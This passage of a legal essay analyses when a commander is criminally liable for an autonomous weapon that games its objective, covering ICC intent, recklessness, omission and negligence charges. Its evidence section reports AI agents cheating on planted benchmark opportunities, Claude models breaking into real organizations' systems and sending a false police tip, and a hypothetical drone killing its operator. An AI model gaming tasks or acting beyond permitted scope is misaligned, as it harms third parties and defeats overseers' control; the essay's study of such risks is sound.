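ICC judges at first disagreed about these words. In 2007 a pre-trial chamber accepted *dolus eventualis* (seeing a result as possible and accepting it). The judges who tried Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader accused of using child soldiers, rejected this standard in 2012. In paragraph 1011 of their judgment they explained that the Statute says "will occur", not "may occur", and that its drafters had deliberately left out dolus eventualis and recklessness. They were less clear in the next paragraph, where they discussed probability and said that a low risk was not enough. The appeal judges settled the matter in 2014 by requiring virtual certainty. Zamani notes that the court kept to the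 strict reading in Katanga's case.

The mental element required for attacks on civilians is still disputed. Article 30 applies "unless otherwise provided", and Article 8, which lists the war crimes, describes this one as "intentionally" directing attacks against civilians. Bo and her co-authors report a debate about whether "intentionally" merely repeats Article 30 or sets its own standard, which might include dolus eventualis.

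### Certainty about the weapon and about the road

In an earlier version of the bridge example, there was a 20 percent chance on any night that a civilian vehicle would approach and that wrecking it would score best. Suppose the commander knows this and does not want a bus destroyed, but approves the settings for one night. On a plain reading of *Lubanga*, he has accepted a risk, which is not enough to meet Article 30.

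Now suppose he approves the same settings for a month. If the nights are independent of one another, the chance of at least one such attack in *n* nights is

1 − 0.8ⁿ,

which is 89 percent for ten nights and 99.9 percent for thirty. He can be virtually certain that the weapon will attack a civilian vehicle during the month, although he would bet against it on any particular night. Whether he meets Article 30 may therefore depend on whether a court sees one decision or thirty.

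He could object that this reasoning would make almost any senior officer guilty. An air force officer who approves a thousand lawful strikes is nearly certain that some will hit civilians by mistake, and nobody says that he intends to attack civilians. But in those strikes the pilots aim at military targets, and a civilian death is a failure or a side effect. At the bridge, the weapon selects the bus as its target because wrecking it achieves the objective. The commander is certain that his weapon will use the method he approved, which is different from being certain that some strikes will go wrong.

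A prosecutor could also make an argument that applies even to a single night. The 20 percent reflects uncertainty about whether a bus will come and a wreck would help, not about what the weapon will do if both are true. A commander who understands this has in effect approved an instruction to attack buses under those conditions. In 2007, the pre-trial judges in Lubanga's case accepted that people who pursue a lawful goal can still share a criminal plan if they agree to commit a crime only under certain conditions. The defence would answer that the test under Article 30 is whether the result *will* occur, and that the commander thought it probably would not. The prosecutor's argument seems stronger, because a person who sets a trap for whoever comes along does not lack intent merely because the road is quiet. No court has decided the point for an autonomous weapon, and Bo, writing in 2025,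 knew of no war crimes prosecution over one.

Both arguments depend on the commander understanding what his settings mean. If it never occurred to him that the weapon might use a bus as a roadblock, he was not certain that it would, and neither argument applies.

### "Wilfully" and recklessness

Additional Protocol I uses a different word, "wilfully". Under Article 85, wilfully making civilians the object of an attack, and so causing death or serious injury, is a grave breach that states must prosecute. The International Committee of the Red Cross reads "wilfully" as covering a person who accepts that a result may happen without being certain of it, but not ordinary negligence. Judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also held that wilfulness includes recklessness, and Bo and colleagues cite the appeal judgment against Pavle Strugar as one example. A commander who took a known risk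 could therefore be guilty under the Protocol but not under the Rome Statute.

Since the Protocol relies on national courts, much depends on where the trial takes place. Common-law countries generally call a person reckless if he foresees a harmful result and takes an unjustifiable risk of causing it. American military prosecutors do not need to prove a war crime under either treaty, because they can charge a soldier with ordinary offences, as they charged William Calley with murder. Murder under American military law includes killing by an inherently dangerous act that shows "wanton disregard of human life".

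The table applies these standards to two commanders. One knew of the 20 percent chance and let the weapon run for a night, while the other never thought about buses.

| Standard | What the prosecutor must prove | He knew of the 20 percent chance | He never thought of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | He wanted to attack civilians | Not met | Not met |
| Article 30 | He wanted it or was virtually certain of it | Disputed | Not met |
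| "Wilfully" in Additional Protocol I | At least that he accepted the possibility | Met if he accepted it | Not met |
| Recklessness | He knowingly took an unjustifiable risk | Met | Not met |
| Negligence | A careful officer would have foreseen and avoided it | Met | Met if a careful officer would have thought of it |

The risk in the first case is plainly unjustifiable. A bus full of passengers is not a lawful target, so the commander could not trade their lives for a military advantage. The advantage was also small, since sparing the bus would on average have let one more enemy vehicle across. He could have spared the bus by adding a single constraint.

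### Bo and Ohlin on reckless attacks

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap* (2021), Bo examined whether the ICC should accept a lower standard for the crime of attacking civilians. She favoured a reading that includes dolus eventualis and recklessness, because it better captures the guilt of someone who launches an attack knowing it may strike a civilian target and accepting that outcome.

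Her second conclusion was that even these lower standards would not be met in most cases where people and machines work together. Recklessness still requires the person to see the risk. As she and her co-authors later explained, operators tend to trust automated systems and monitor them too little, and a complicated display may hide the danger they would have to notice. A commander who never thought about buses would therefore escape liability under both the old standard and the new one.

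The legal scholar Jens David Ohlin had raised a more basic objection in *Targeting and the Concept of Intent* (2013). The law of war allows an attack on a military target even if the attacker expects it to kill civilians, as long as the expected deaths are not excessive relative to the military advantage. An officer who bombs an ammunition depot next to a farmhouse may foresee the farmer's death and accept it. If accepting a risk to civilians amounted to intentionally attacking them, he would be guilty however important the depot was, and the proportionality rule would have no effect.

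This objection is strong against a general lowering of the standard, but a narrower change would avoid it. A court could ask whether the attacker was reckless about the nature of his *target*, and leave harm to bystanders to the rule on proportionality. The officer at the depot has no doubt about what he is attacking, so he is not reckless in this sense. A soldier who fires at a figure in the dark, aware that it may well be a farmer, is reckless, and so is a commander who knows that his weapon may select a bus. Bo describes the guilty user as one who accepts that the attack may hit a civilian target, which fits this narrower test better than one covering every risk to civilians.

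Ohlin returned to the problem in a 2016 article on autonomous weapons, arguing that a commander can be guilty of committing war crimes through such a weapon whether or not the weapon is any kind of moral agent. But he expected the typical guilty commander to be reckless, and thought international criminal law poorly suited to reckless offenders. It has few lesser offences comparable to manslaughter, so judges must either treat a reckless commander like a deliberate killer or acquit him. Ohlin's graduated scheme of liability would give them an option between the two.

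That seems a better solution than stretching the word "intentionally". A court could tell the public accurately what the commander did, and judges would have less reason to fear convicting him of a more serious crime than he committed. However, Bo warns that courts may blame the wrong person for "known and unjustifiable risks". Studies of aviation accidents found that investigators kept blaming pilots even as automation took over more of the flying. A reckless-attack offence would need to require that the accused personally knew of the risk, or courts could wrongly blame sergeants in the same way.

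### Leaving the weapon switched on

The commander only watched between the first wreck at 02:00 and the second at 04:00, and it is unclear whether doing nothing can count as committing the crime. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime*, which introduces another article by Bo, raises this question with a similar example, in which a weapon set to attack tanks instead attacks a bus full of civilians.

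In criminal law, commission by omission means committing an offence by failing to prevent a result that one had a duty to prevent. A parent who lets a child starve, for example, can be guilty of murder. The drafters of the Rome Statute considered a general rule on omissions but could not agree on one. Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to act, though Bo and her co-authors report disagreement about whether customary law contains such a rule for everyone.

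Liability also depends on how the crime is defined. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that commission by omission is usually limited to crimes defined by a result. Under the Protocol, the attack must kill or seriously injure someone, and failing to stop a weapon can cause a death. The Rome Statute punishes directing an attack, whatever the result, and someone who merely watches is not obviously directing one.

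The commander had a duty to act, because Article 57 of the Protocol requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A prosecutor could also avoid the law on omissions by arguing that the commander was still conducting the attack he had begun. He alone could decide whether the weapon stayed on, and from 02:00 he chose to leave it on. This argument fairly describes someone who controls a weapon in operation, but a cautious ICC judge might reject it as a way around the drafters' refusal to adopt a general rule on omissions.

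The mental element must still be proved separately. After the weapon has wrecked one bus, the commander knows what it does to buses but may not know that another is coming. In the earlier version of the example, he knows from the radio message that one is coming. If he kept that message from the sergeant, the rule on acting through another person could also apply.

### Precautions and lesser charges

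A commander who never thought of buses has a good defence to all these charges, but he may still have broken the law of war. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and to take all feasible precautions in choosing their means and methods, so anyone who gives a weapon control of a road for a night should find out who else uses it.

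Breaking this rule is not in itself a war crime under either treaty. A court can treat a lack of precautions as evidence that the commander meant to attack civilians, but carelessness alone is not enough. It is also unclear what verification means when a weapon picks its own targets. Bo and colleagues ask whether the commander has to know the particular target, the type of target, or the features that will make the weapon fire. Knowing the type would not have helped the passengers. The commander knew he had set the weapon against enemy vehicles, but not that it would attack other vehicles to stop them, so he needed to know what could make it fire.

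National law can punish the carelessness itself. Some states make certain war crimes punishable even when committed negligently, and others treat such conduct as a disciplinary offence. American military law also punishes involuntary manslaughter by culpable negligence and the lesser offence of negligent homicide, which requires only a lack of due care. Soldiers are normally immune from prosecution for killing in war, but only if the killing complies with the law of war.

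Dereliction of duty is the easiest charge to bring. Under Article 92 of the American military code, the prosecutor must prove that the accused had certain duties, that he knew or reasonably should have known of them, and that he failed to perform them willfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency. The charge requires neither a subordinate's crime nor an intention to harm anyone. A weapon's manual may make the duty clearer than it would be for a commander of soldiers, for instance by requiring the user to survey civilian traffic before each use. The commander can rely on the people who built and tested the weapon to have done their work properly, but he must still perform his own duties.

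Prosecutors have used the charge of negligent dereliction of duty against a leader for a careless order. In November 2005, American marines killed 24 Iraqis in Haditha after a roadside bomb killed a fellow marine. Staff Sergeant Frank Wuterich, who led the squad, had told his men something like "shoot first and ask questions later". In 2012 he pleaded guilty to the charge over that instruction, and prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges. He lost his rank but did not go to prison.

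Many people thought this outcome far too light, and it shows the charge's main weakness, which is that it covers the accused's failure in his duty to his own armed forces but largely leaves out the people who died. Still, the charge may accurately describe the offence of a commander who carelessly approved a weapon's settings. Armed forces can also act without any charge. DKI APCSS gives the example of a ship's captain who loses her command after a collision while she was asleep, because she was responsible for how her crew worked in her absence.

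### The dispute over a gap

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that criminal law would leave most unlawful killings by fully autonomous weapons unpunished. If the weapon is compared to a soldier, its commander did not order the particular attack, and if it is compared to any other weapon, its operator probably did not foresee the attack. On the report's account, a person is directly responsible under either comparison only if he deployed the weapon intending to commit a crime. Where several people shaped the weapon's behavior, the operator and the programmer could each blame the other.

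The organization does not think compensation would make up for this. Punishment is supposed to deter future offenders and to show victims that someone wronged them, and paying a family for a dead child does neither in the same way.

Heller (2023) considers the argument overstated. He agrees that a gap exists when a weapon does something no one thought possible, but says the same gap exists for human soldiers. A bombardier commits no war crime if an unexpected wind carries his bombs into a village. A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank also commits none, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. He thinks a gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one armies already have.

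The American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 supports his account of the existing law. A gunship crew mistook the hospital for a nearby building held by the Taliban and killed 42 people. The U.S. military disciplined sixteen of its members but brought no criminal charges, because investigators concluded that none of them had known they were attacking a hospital.

Heller's reply has two weak points. He counts a user as responsible if he activates a weapon knowing that a war crime *could* result, although he acknowledges in a footnote that the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge. At the ICC, the responsibility gap therefore remains for a user who merely takes that risk. Heller also imagines a weapon that confuses police uniforms with military ones. The programmer knows about this flaw but the officer who uses the weapon does not, and Heller would convict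 the programmer of aiding and abetting. However, if the officer is innocent, there is no crime for the programmer to aid. A prosecutor would have to show that the programmer committed the crime through the officer, which requires the programmer's own intent.

The comparison with human mistakes also leaves out the case at the bridge, where the weapon used the bus as a roadblock rather than mistaking it for something else. A lieutenant who did that would be a war criminal. Specification gaming can therefore lead to acts that would be crimes if a soldier committed them but for which nobody may be guilty, and comparing how many honest mistakes soldiers and weapons make won't reveal this difference.

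Heller could answer that armies should also count the murders that soldiers commit. He argues that if engineers can make a weapon that never attacks anything it identifies as civilian, it would improve on soldiers, who often carry out illegal orders. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, adds that the state must show that a weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would in the same situation. That is a sensible test for deciding whether to use a weapon, but it does not settle who is guilty after a particular attack, and knowing that soldiers kill more people on average would be of little help to the passengers' families.

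Bo objects that Heller treats the existing gap as inevitable. Officers often call a strike a mistake when several people contributed to it, and each can tell himself that someone else was responsible. She would rather change the rules on acts, intent and causation than accept the gap just because armies are used to it. Heller's strongest answer is that a user who has seen a weapon behave unlawfully once "could hardly plead ignorance" if he used it again. *I Plead Ignorance* (2026) disputes this, arguing that modern AI is so unintuitive that users can remain unaware of a risk even after an earlier attack has killed civilians.

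Human Rights Watch is right that a gap exists at the ICC, but its account applies less well to countries that punish recklessness or negligence. Heller is right that much of the gap is old. For the commander at the bridge, the size of the gap depends on the court and on whether he thought about buses. If he did not, only negligence charges remain for the first attack. Regardless of any trial, the state that used the weapon may owe reparation under international law, and victims may be able to bring civil claims.

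### The charges side by side

In the table, "open" means a court could convict the commander if the prosecutor proved the necessary facts. "Doubtful" means the law is unsettled, and "closed" means the charge is not available.

| Charge | Lieutenant's commander | Weapon's commander |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking civilians himself, at the ICC | Closed, because the lieutenant made the attack | Open if he wanted the attack or was virtually certain of it; doubtful if he knew only that the weapon would attack a bus if one came |
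| Attacking civilians himself, in a court that accepts recklessness | Closed, because the lieutenant made the attack | Open if he knew of the risk |
| Attacking civilians through another person | Open if he used the lieutenant to commit the crime | Closed for the weapon; open if he used an unwitting operator |
| Ordering the attack | Open | Closed for the weapon; open if he ordered an operator to make the attack |
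| Command responsibility | Open | Closed for the weapon, in the view of most scholars; open for an operator's crime |
| Committing the crime by failing to stop the attack | Doubtful, but command responsibility usually covers the same conduct | Doubtful, especially at the ICC |
| Failing to take precautions, as a war crime in itself | Closed | Closed |
| Manslaughter or negligent homicide under national law | Doubtful, because the lieutenant's deliberate crime may break the causal link | Open where national law covers such deaths in war |
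| Dereliction of duty under national military law | Open | Open |

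## Proving what the commander knew about the weapon

Most of the charges still open against the commander depend on whether he foresaw that the weapon might wreck a bus. Few officers will admit that in court, so the prosecutor has to infer it from what the commander read, saw and heard before he switched the weapon on.

### What can put a commander on notice

Test results are usually the best evidence, because they can concern the same weapon with the same settings. If the commander received a test report stating that the weapon wrecked civilian vehicles to block a road, he can hardly claim he did not foresee that it might do the same to a bus. But the engineers may have recorded those runs as successes because few enemy vehicles crossed, and a commander who read only the summary would have learned that the weapon worked well. The full report could still give him "reason to know", since it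 was available to him, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove recklessness.

An incident in the field is harder to overlook. If the weapon has already wrecked a civilian vehicle at another crossing, the commander knows the danger exists outside a simulator. A software update since then helps his defense only if he had some reason to believe that it addressed the cause of the attack.

The maker's warnings matter if they are specific. A commander who had read that "the system may disable any vehicle to obstruct a route" would know what to worry about at the bridge. "The system may behave unexpectedly" is too vague for that, and manufacturers have a motive to print such sentences in every manual to protect themselves from lawsuits.

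A commander with none of this information may still know in general that optimizers find means their users did not want. The appeal judges in Blaškić's case refused to convict a commander merely because he knew that soldiers sometimes commit crimes, and the weapon's commander will argue that his general knowledge is also not enough. Whether that argument should succeed depends partly on how common specification gaming is.

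### How often AI agents game their tasks

The best measurements come from AI agents that carry out tasks on computers. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine current agents in ten categories of work, from mathematical research to board games. The tasks led agents to expect that they should work honestly, and most contained a clue to a way of cheating. In one task, an agent had to use visual evidence to work out where a photograph was taken, but the image's metadata pointed to a file containing the answer. Trying to read that file counted as cheating, even though finding the clue did not.

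Average scores ranged from 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7. The researchers also repeated the tests on four agents with the words "Don't cheat!" added to the instructions:

| Agent | Lowest category | Highest category | Average, original instructions | Average, told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 100% | 47.4% | 2.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 100% | 46.0% | 13.1% |
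| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0% | 82% | 36.7% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 100% | 74.9% | 58.9% |

These tests resemble mission-type orders in that they leave many limits unstated. Phan and colleagues did this deliberately, reasoning that an interviewer can expect a candidate's own work without listing every form of cheating. A commander likewise expects subordinates to know that they may use only lawful means. The agents often ignored the unstated limits. Stating the limit reduced cheating by all four, but Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated in most categories. A milder reminder to submit its own work slightly raised its average cheating rate, to 79.6 percent.

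Phan and colleagues also tested two models from 2025. GPT-5 cheated on 95 percent of the photograph tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro on none. When an interviewer asked them to factor a large number without using code, GPT-5 cheated 100 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60 percent. On protein design, GPT-5 cheated 5 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. On matched tasks, these older models found fewer of the planted clues than three newer models did, and acted on fewer of those they found. A commander therefore should not assume that a more capable system will behave better.

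Training may explain part of this. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning that trained them to reason through problems. The training raised the rate of specification gaming by 32 to 170 percent. In one of the eight test settings, an agent short of its sales quota could reach it only by recording invalid sales. A direct instruction not to do so brought the rate close to zero, but similar instructions worked less well on coding tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues caution that real users will seldom know every exploit in advance and so cannot write such exact prohibitions.

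In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published results for five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model. All five models tried to cheat, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. UK AISI used another AI model to look for cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds because that model may have missed some.

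*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rated two earlier studies of reward hacking (also called specification gaming) as a consistent but weak signal. In one of them, researchers first trained the models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, which may not happen in ordinary development. The newer tests avoid this problem, but their designers planted the opportunities to cheat, so the cheating rates do not measure how often an agent would meet such an opportunity in real use.

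Good results can also be misleading. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes simple text-based environments with a visible score and a hidden safety goal. In one of them, models appeared safe only because they had misunderstood the environment. Results also depend on the software around a model. When Phan and colleagues ran Muse Spark 1.3 with a general-purpose set of tools instead of its developer's own, its average cheating rate rose from 41.6 to 96.6 percent. If a contractor connects a weapon's software to a new control system, its earlier results, good or bad, are not a reliable guide to how it will behave.

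### Claude's intrusions into real systems

Some agents have also done unwanted things outside their intended test environments. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents involving its Claude models. In each, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. The models entered the systems of real organizations, and one attacked a company with almost the same name as its fictional target.

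Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued goals of their own. They were trying to complete the exercise, and nobody had told them which systems were off limits. In July the company described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything around them was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. The change matters for notice, because an officer who had read only the July account would have had less reason to worry about the models themselves.

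Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. An officer who relied on similar tests could fairly argue that he had no warning, at least until the company published its findings.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes related behavior in tests where UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less serious cases from October, such as Claude working around restrictions on data access and submitting forms on real websites when it should not have. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), one model sent a police department a false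 tip about a homicide. Anthropic considered the real-world impact of the October cases minimal.

An officer who plans to release a cyber weapon built on such a model should take these accounts as a direct warning, since the task is much the same. They are far less relevant to a weapon that fires shells, such as the one at the bridge, which minimizes a number and has no chain of reasoning that could explain away the evidence. Another limit is that the models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released products.

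One experiment bears on weapons more generally. Anthropic replayed part of the incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked the company with the similar name, and changed the information given to the model. With nothing changed, the model acted against the company's system in about 69 percent of replays. Evidence that the company was a real, long-established business made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23 percent, and a direct message from the operator cut it to zero. The model had already identified the company as real, but it lacked a clear limit. The commander at the bridge also left out a limit, although his weapon would need it as a constraint in its settings.

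The incidents also show why a court should be careful with percentages. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's July count of six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. When Anthropic later built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution was outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. Two newer models did so in 31 and 33 percent. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high, because the simulation software was trying to provoke bad behavior. A prosecutor would quote the 82 percent and a defense lawyer the one in 23,500, so a court should ask which conditions were closer to those the commander faced.

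### The rogue drone and the record of fielded weapons

A well-known story about a weapon that gamed its objective turned out to be a thought experiment. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI test and operations for the U.S. Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. In his account, a human operator sometimes refused the drone permission to fire, so it killed the operator for keeping it from earning points. After its trainers penalized it for that, it destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's commands.

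News outlets around the world reported this as a real simulation. The Air Force denied running one, and Hamilton said he had misspoken. He had been describing a hypothetical from outside the military, though he still thought the outcome plausible. The story is therefore not evidence of how any weapon has behaved. It is more useful for showing what officers knew, because after June 2023 a commander could not easily claim that the idea was unknown in his profession.

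No publicly documented case of specification gaming involves a fielded weapon. Fielded weapons with automated functions have killed the wrong people for other reasons, such as misidentifying a target. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft after mistaking them for enemy missiles.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence that the problem is rare in weapons. Armed forces keep many test results secret, and few of their weapons have yet been as free to choose their means as AI agents are on computers. Investigators might also misread a case. If they found the wrecked bus without the weapon's records, they would probably assume the weapon had mistaken the bus for a troop carrier.

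### Whether general knowledge is enough

A commander's general knowledge that an optimizing weapon may find an unwanted solution is weak proof that he accepted the risk. If a prosecutor could rely on that knowledge alone, everyone who uses such a weapon today would be reckless, however carefully he had prepared, which is the result the judges in Blaškić's case wanted to avoid. The risk also varies widely by task. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2 percent of board games and in every test that asked for professional documents, so a commander who knows that an agent sometimes games its task does not know from that alone whether it will do so on a particular mission.

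But general knowledge about optimizers is more useful than general knowledge about soldiers. Every optimizer gives no weight to what its objective and constraints leave out, so a commander can learn what it will ignore by reading them. Only some soldiers commit crimes, and a commander cannot tell which ones by rereading his order. At the bridge, he would have seen that the objective and constraints did not mention civilian vehicles. If he also knew that buses used the road and that a wreck would block it, he could have foreseen the attack.

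General knowledge can therefore turn harmless-looking facts into a warning, but it is not enough by itself. The prosecutor still has to prove that the commander knew those facts and, for recklessness, that he put them together. *I Plead Ignorance* raises the objection that modern AI is too unintuitive for users to see such risks. This is plausible for an agent whose behavior changes with its wording or its tools, but much less so for a weapon with one objective and one constraint.

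### Six strikes in 400 simulated runs

In a new version of the bridge example, with invented figures, engineers test the weapon in 400 simulated missions before the commander receives it. It strikes a civilian vehicle in 6 of them, a rate of 6/400 = 1.5 percent. The commander reads the result, and his brigade plans to use the weapon on 40 missions with the same settings. If the missions are independent and the simulation is realistic, the chance of at least one such strike is

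1 − 0.985⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45,

or about 45 percent. The expected number of missions with a strike is 40 × 0.015 = 0.6.

| Threshold | One mission (1.5 percent) | Forty missions (45 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial likelihood | Not met | Arguable |
| Reason to know | Met | Met |
| Ordinary course of events | Not met | Not met |

The test for ordering, "substantial likelihood", would matter here only if a human operator committed the crime. A risk of 1.5 percent falls well short of it. A risk of 45 percent is harder to classify because the ICTY never set a figure. The test's wording doesn't require a crime to be more likely than not, and many people would call a 45 percent risk substantial.

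Whether a commander had "reason to know" depends more on the kind of information he has than on a percentage. The six strikes happened in tests of his own weapon, with the settings he means to use, and anyone can replay the records to find out why. If a platoon had destroyed civilian vehicles on 6 of its last 400 missions, its commander would have to ask questions, and the same facts about a weapon are no less alarming. Even if command responsibility does not apply to the weapon, the test result could help prove negligence or dereliction of duty if the commander did nothing about it.

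The ICC interprets "ordinary course of events" to require virtual certainty, and both figures are far below that standard. If the chance of a strike is 1.5 percent per mission, the chance of at least one strike does not reach 99 percent until the 305th mission.

The 1.5 percent is an average over all 400 runs, whether or not a civilian vehicle approached the bridge. Suppose one approached in only 24 runs. The weapon then struck in 6 of those 24, or 25 percent. If the commander knows that a bus comes every night on the real road, his risk for one mission is nearer 25 percent than 1.5 percent, assuming other conditions match the simulation. Over 17 nightly missions, the chance of at least one strike exceeds 99 percent. His knowledge of the traffic can therefore matter more than the number of missions, and if he quotes the average from the test report, he may be understating a risk he could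 have worked out.

Six strikes are also too few for a precise estimate. A 95 percent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.55 to 3.2 percent, which puts the risk over 40 missions between 20 and 73 percent. Even if the weapon had struck no civilian vehicle in 400 runs, the true rate could still be about 0.75 percent, or a 26 percent risk over 40 missions. A commander with that result would have a good defence because he had no specific warning, but he could not honestly say that the test had ruled out the danger.

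### The single mission or the campaign

A court should choose between the 1.5 and 45 percent figures according to what the accused decided. A battalion commander who switches the weapon on for one night has taken only that night's risk, and other officers' use of the same weapon elsewhere does not make him guiltier. A brigade commander who approves the settings for all 40 missions has made one decision with a 45 percent chance of at least one strike, and a court should judge him on that figure. The ICTY's test supports this because it measures the likelihood of a crime in the execution of the order, and his order covers 40 missions.

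An army could exploit this rule by having 40 officers each approve one mission. Each could then point to a risk of 1.5 percent, although together they had created the same 45 percent risk. The rule is still fair to those officers, who may know nothing of one another's missions. But somebody decided to issue the weapon to all 40 with the same settings, and a prosecutor should look for that person. If one commander plans to use the weapon for 40 nights and approves the settings each evening, a court should judge him on the whole plan, not on each approval separately.

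The larger figure, however, is the chance that *some* civilian vehicle will be hit during the campaign, while the charge concerns a particular bus. A court that relied on that figure alone would also convict senior officers because their commands are large. The better evidence against the brigade commander is that he knew of a repeatable fault and approved 40 missions without having anyone correct it.

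The calculation also assumes that the missions are independent. If all 40 take place at one bridge, the same bus may pass every night or no bus may pass at all. In the extreme case, the weapon would strike every night on 1.5 percent of roads and never on the others. The chance of any strike during 40 missions on one road would be 1.5 percent, but if one happened, 39 more would follow unless somebody intervened. The average would still be 0.6 strikes, but the commander would learn from the first one that he was on a road where the weapon would strike every night.

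After that first strike, neither the 1.5 percent figure nor the 45 percent figure reflects what the commander knows. If he approves the same settings for the same road the next evening, the prosecutor can use the wreck as well as the test report to prove what he knew.

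## Giving an order to an optimizing weapon and supervising it

Most of the evidence in a case against the commander at the bridge would come from before the launch, including the order he gave, the settings he approved and the test results he read. Careful preparation can improve that evidence and may also keep the passengers alive. The obvious model for that preparation is how people give orders to each other, though officers misread one another's orders surprisingly often.

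### How well officers understand one another's intent

Shattuck's *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* describes an experiment with four active-duty U.S. Army battalions. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to write their own order, including a statement of intent. His four company commanders then had a week to write theirs and brief them back to him.

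An investigator read the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, a company could not carry out its mission but could still serve the battalion commander's larger aims. In the other, the company had finished its mission easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander said how he expected each company commander to respond, and later compared their answers with his own.

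This produced 32 decisions. The battalion commanders thought that 17 of them, or 53 percent, matched their intent, but Shattuck considers that count generous. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the information and reached the expected decision by luck. In three others, the decision was substantially different from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". Excluding those six leaves 11 of 32, or 34 percent.

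The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, and those who had served longer were no better at matching their commander's intent. Those who matched it had gone back to the written statement of intent, which those who missed it generally had not done. Some waited for more information, some kept to a mission that no longer served its purpose, and some understood a term such as "delay" differently from their superior.

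Sixteen company commanders are a small sample. The situation reports also described moments when the plan no longer fitted, so 34 percent is not the success rate for ordinary orders. But armies write intent statements for those moments. The mismatches concerned tactics, so they aren't evidence of whether soldiers understand that they must spare civilians. A weapon that occasionally misses its commander's tactical intent may therefore be no worse than human company commanders, but one that wrecks buses is worse than almost all of them.

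### What could replace a backbrief

In a backbrief, a subordinate explains in his own words how he plans to carry out an order, so that the commander can correct him before the operation starts. If the lieutenant had said "I'll block the road with the first vehicle that comes along", his commander could have asked which vehicles he meant. If the commander had heard that plan and said nothing, a prosecutor could have used his silence as good evidence that he accepted it.

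The company commanders in Shattuck's experiment had all briefed their plans back, but most went wrong by the stricter count. A backbrief covers the plan, but their difficulties began when the plan failed. A commander learns more by also asking what the subordinate would do if the road were blocked or the enemy did not come.

With a weapon, the simplest substitute is a readback of its settings. Hepworth and colleagues include one in a fictional story about an unarmed vehicle that confirms its mission, route and main constraints before it leaves to evacuate a wounded soldier. A readback would catch a mistyped time, but it would not have saved the bus passengers, because the weapon at the bridge could have repeated its objective and constraint perfectly. A fluent readback can also mislead. If a language model handles the conversation and separate software plans the attacks, the model's readback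 may include a constraint to spare civilians that the planning software doesn't have. The readback therefore has to come from the settings that the planning software uses.

A commander can learn more from a displayed plan, since "destroy next vehicle at the bend" would alarm any officer. But a plan displayed at 21:00 is based on one forecast of the night, and the weapon will replan when the bus appears.

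Simulation is the closest a commander can get to asking the weapon "what would you do if". He can use Shattuck's method. His staff describe situations that the settings do not mention, such as a bus approaching, an ambulance that needs to cross, or an enemy driver who gets out with his hands up. He writes down what he would expect the weapon to do before he looks at what it does. Engineers can repeat each situation hundreds of times, which no battalion commander could do with his officers.

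These tests can also produce lucky matches like the three in the experiment. A weapon may spare a bus only because wrecking it would not have advanced its objective, so the useful runs are those in which a bus appears and wrecking it would help.

Suppose the commander wants 95 percent confidence that the weapon would strike fewer than 1 in 100 such buses. If it strikes none in *n* independent runs, he needs

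0.99ⁿ < 0.05,

which requires 299 runs. In the earlier example, a civilian vehicle approached in only 24 of 400 simulated missions. At that rate, engineers would have to run about 5,000 ordinary missions to see 299 civilian vehicles, and a wreck would not have helped in all of them. They should put a bus on a narrow road in every run instead. The result holds only as far as the simulation resembles the real road.

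### Two verdicts on mission command for machines

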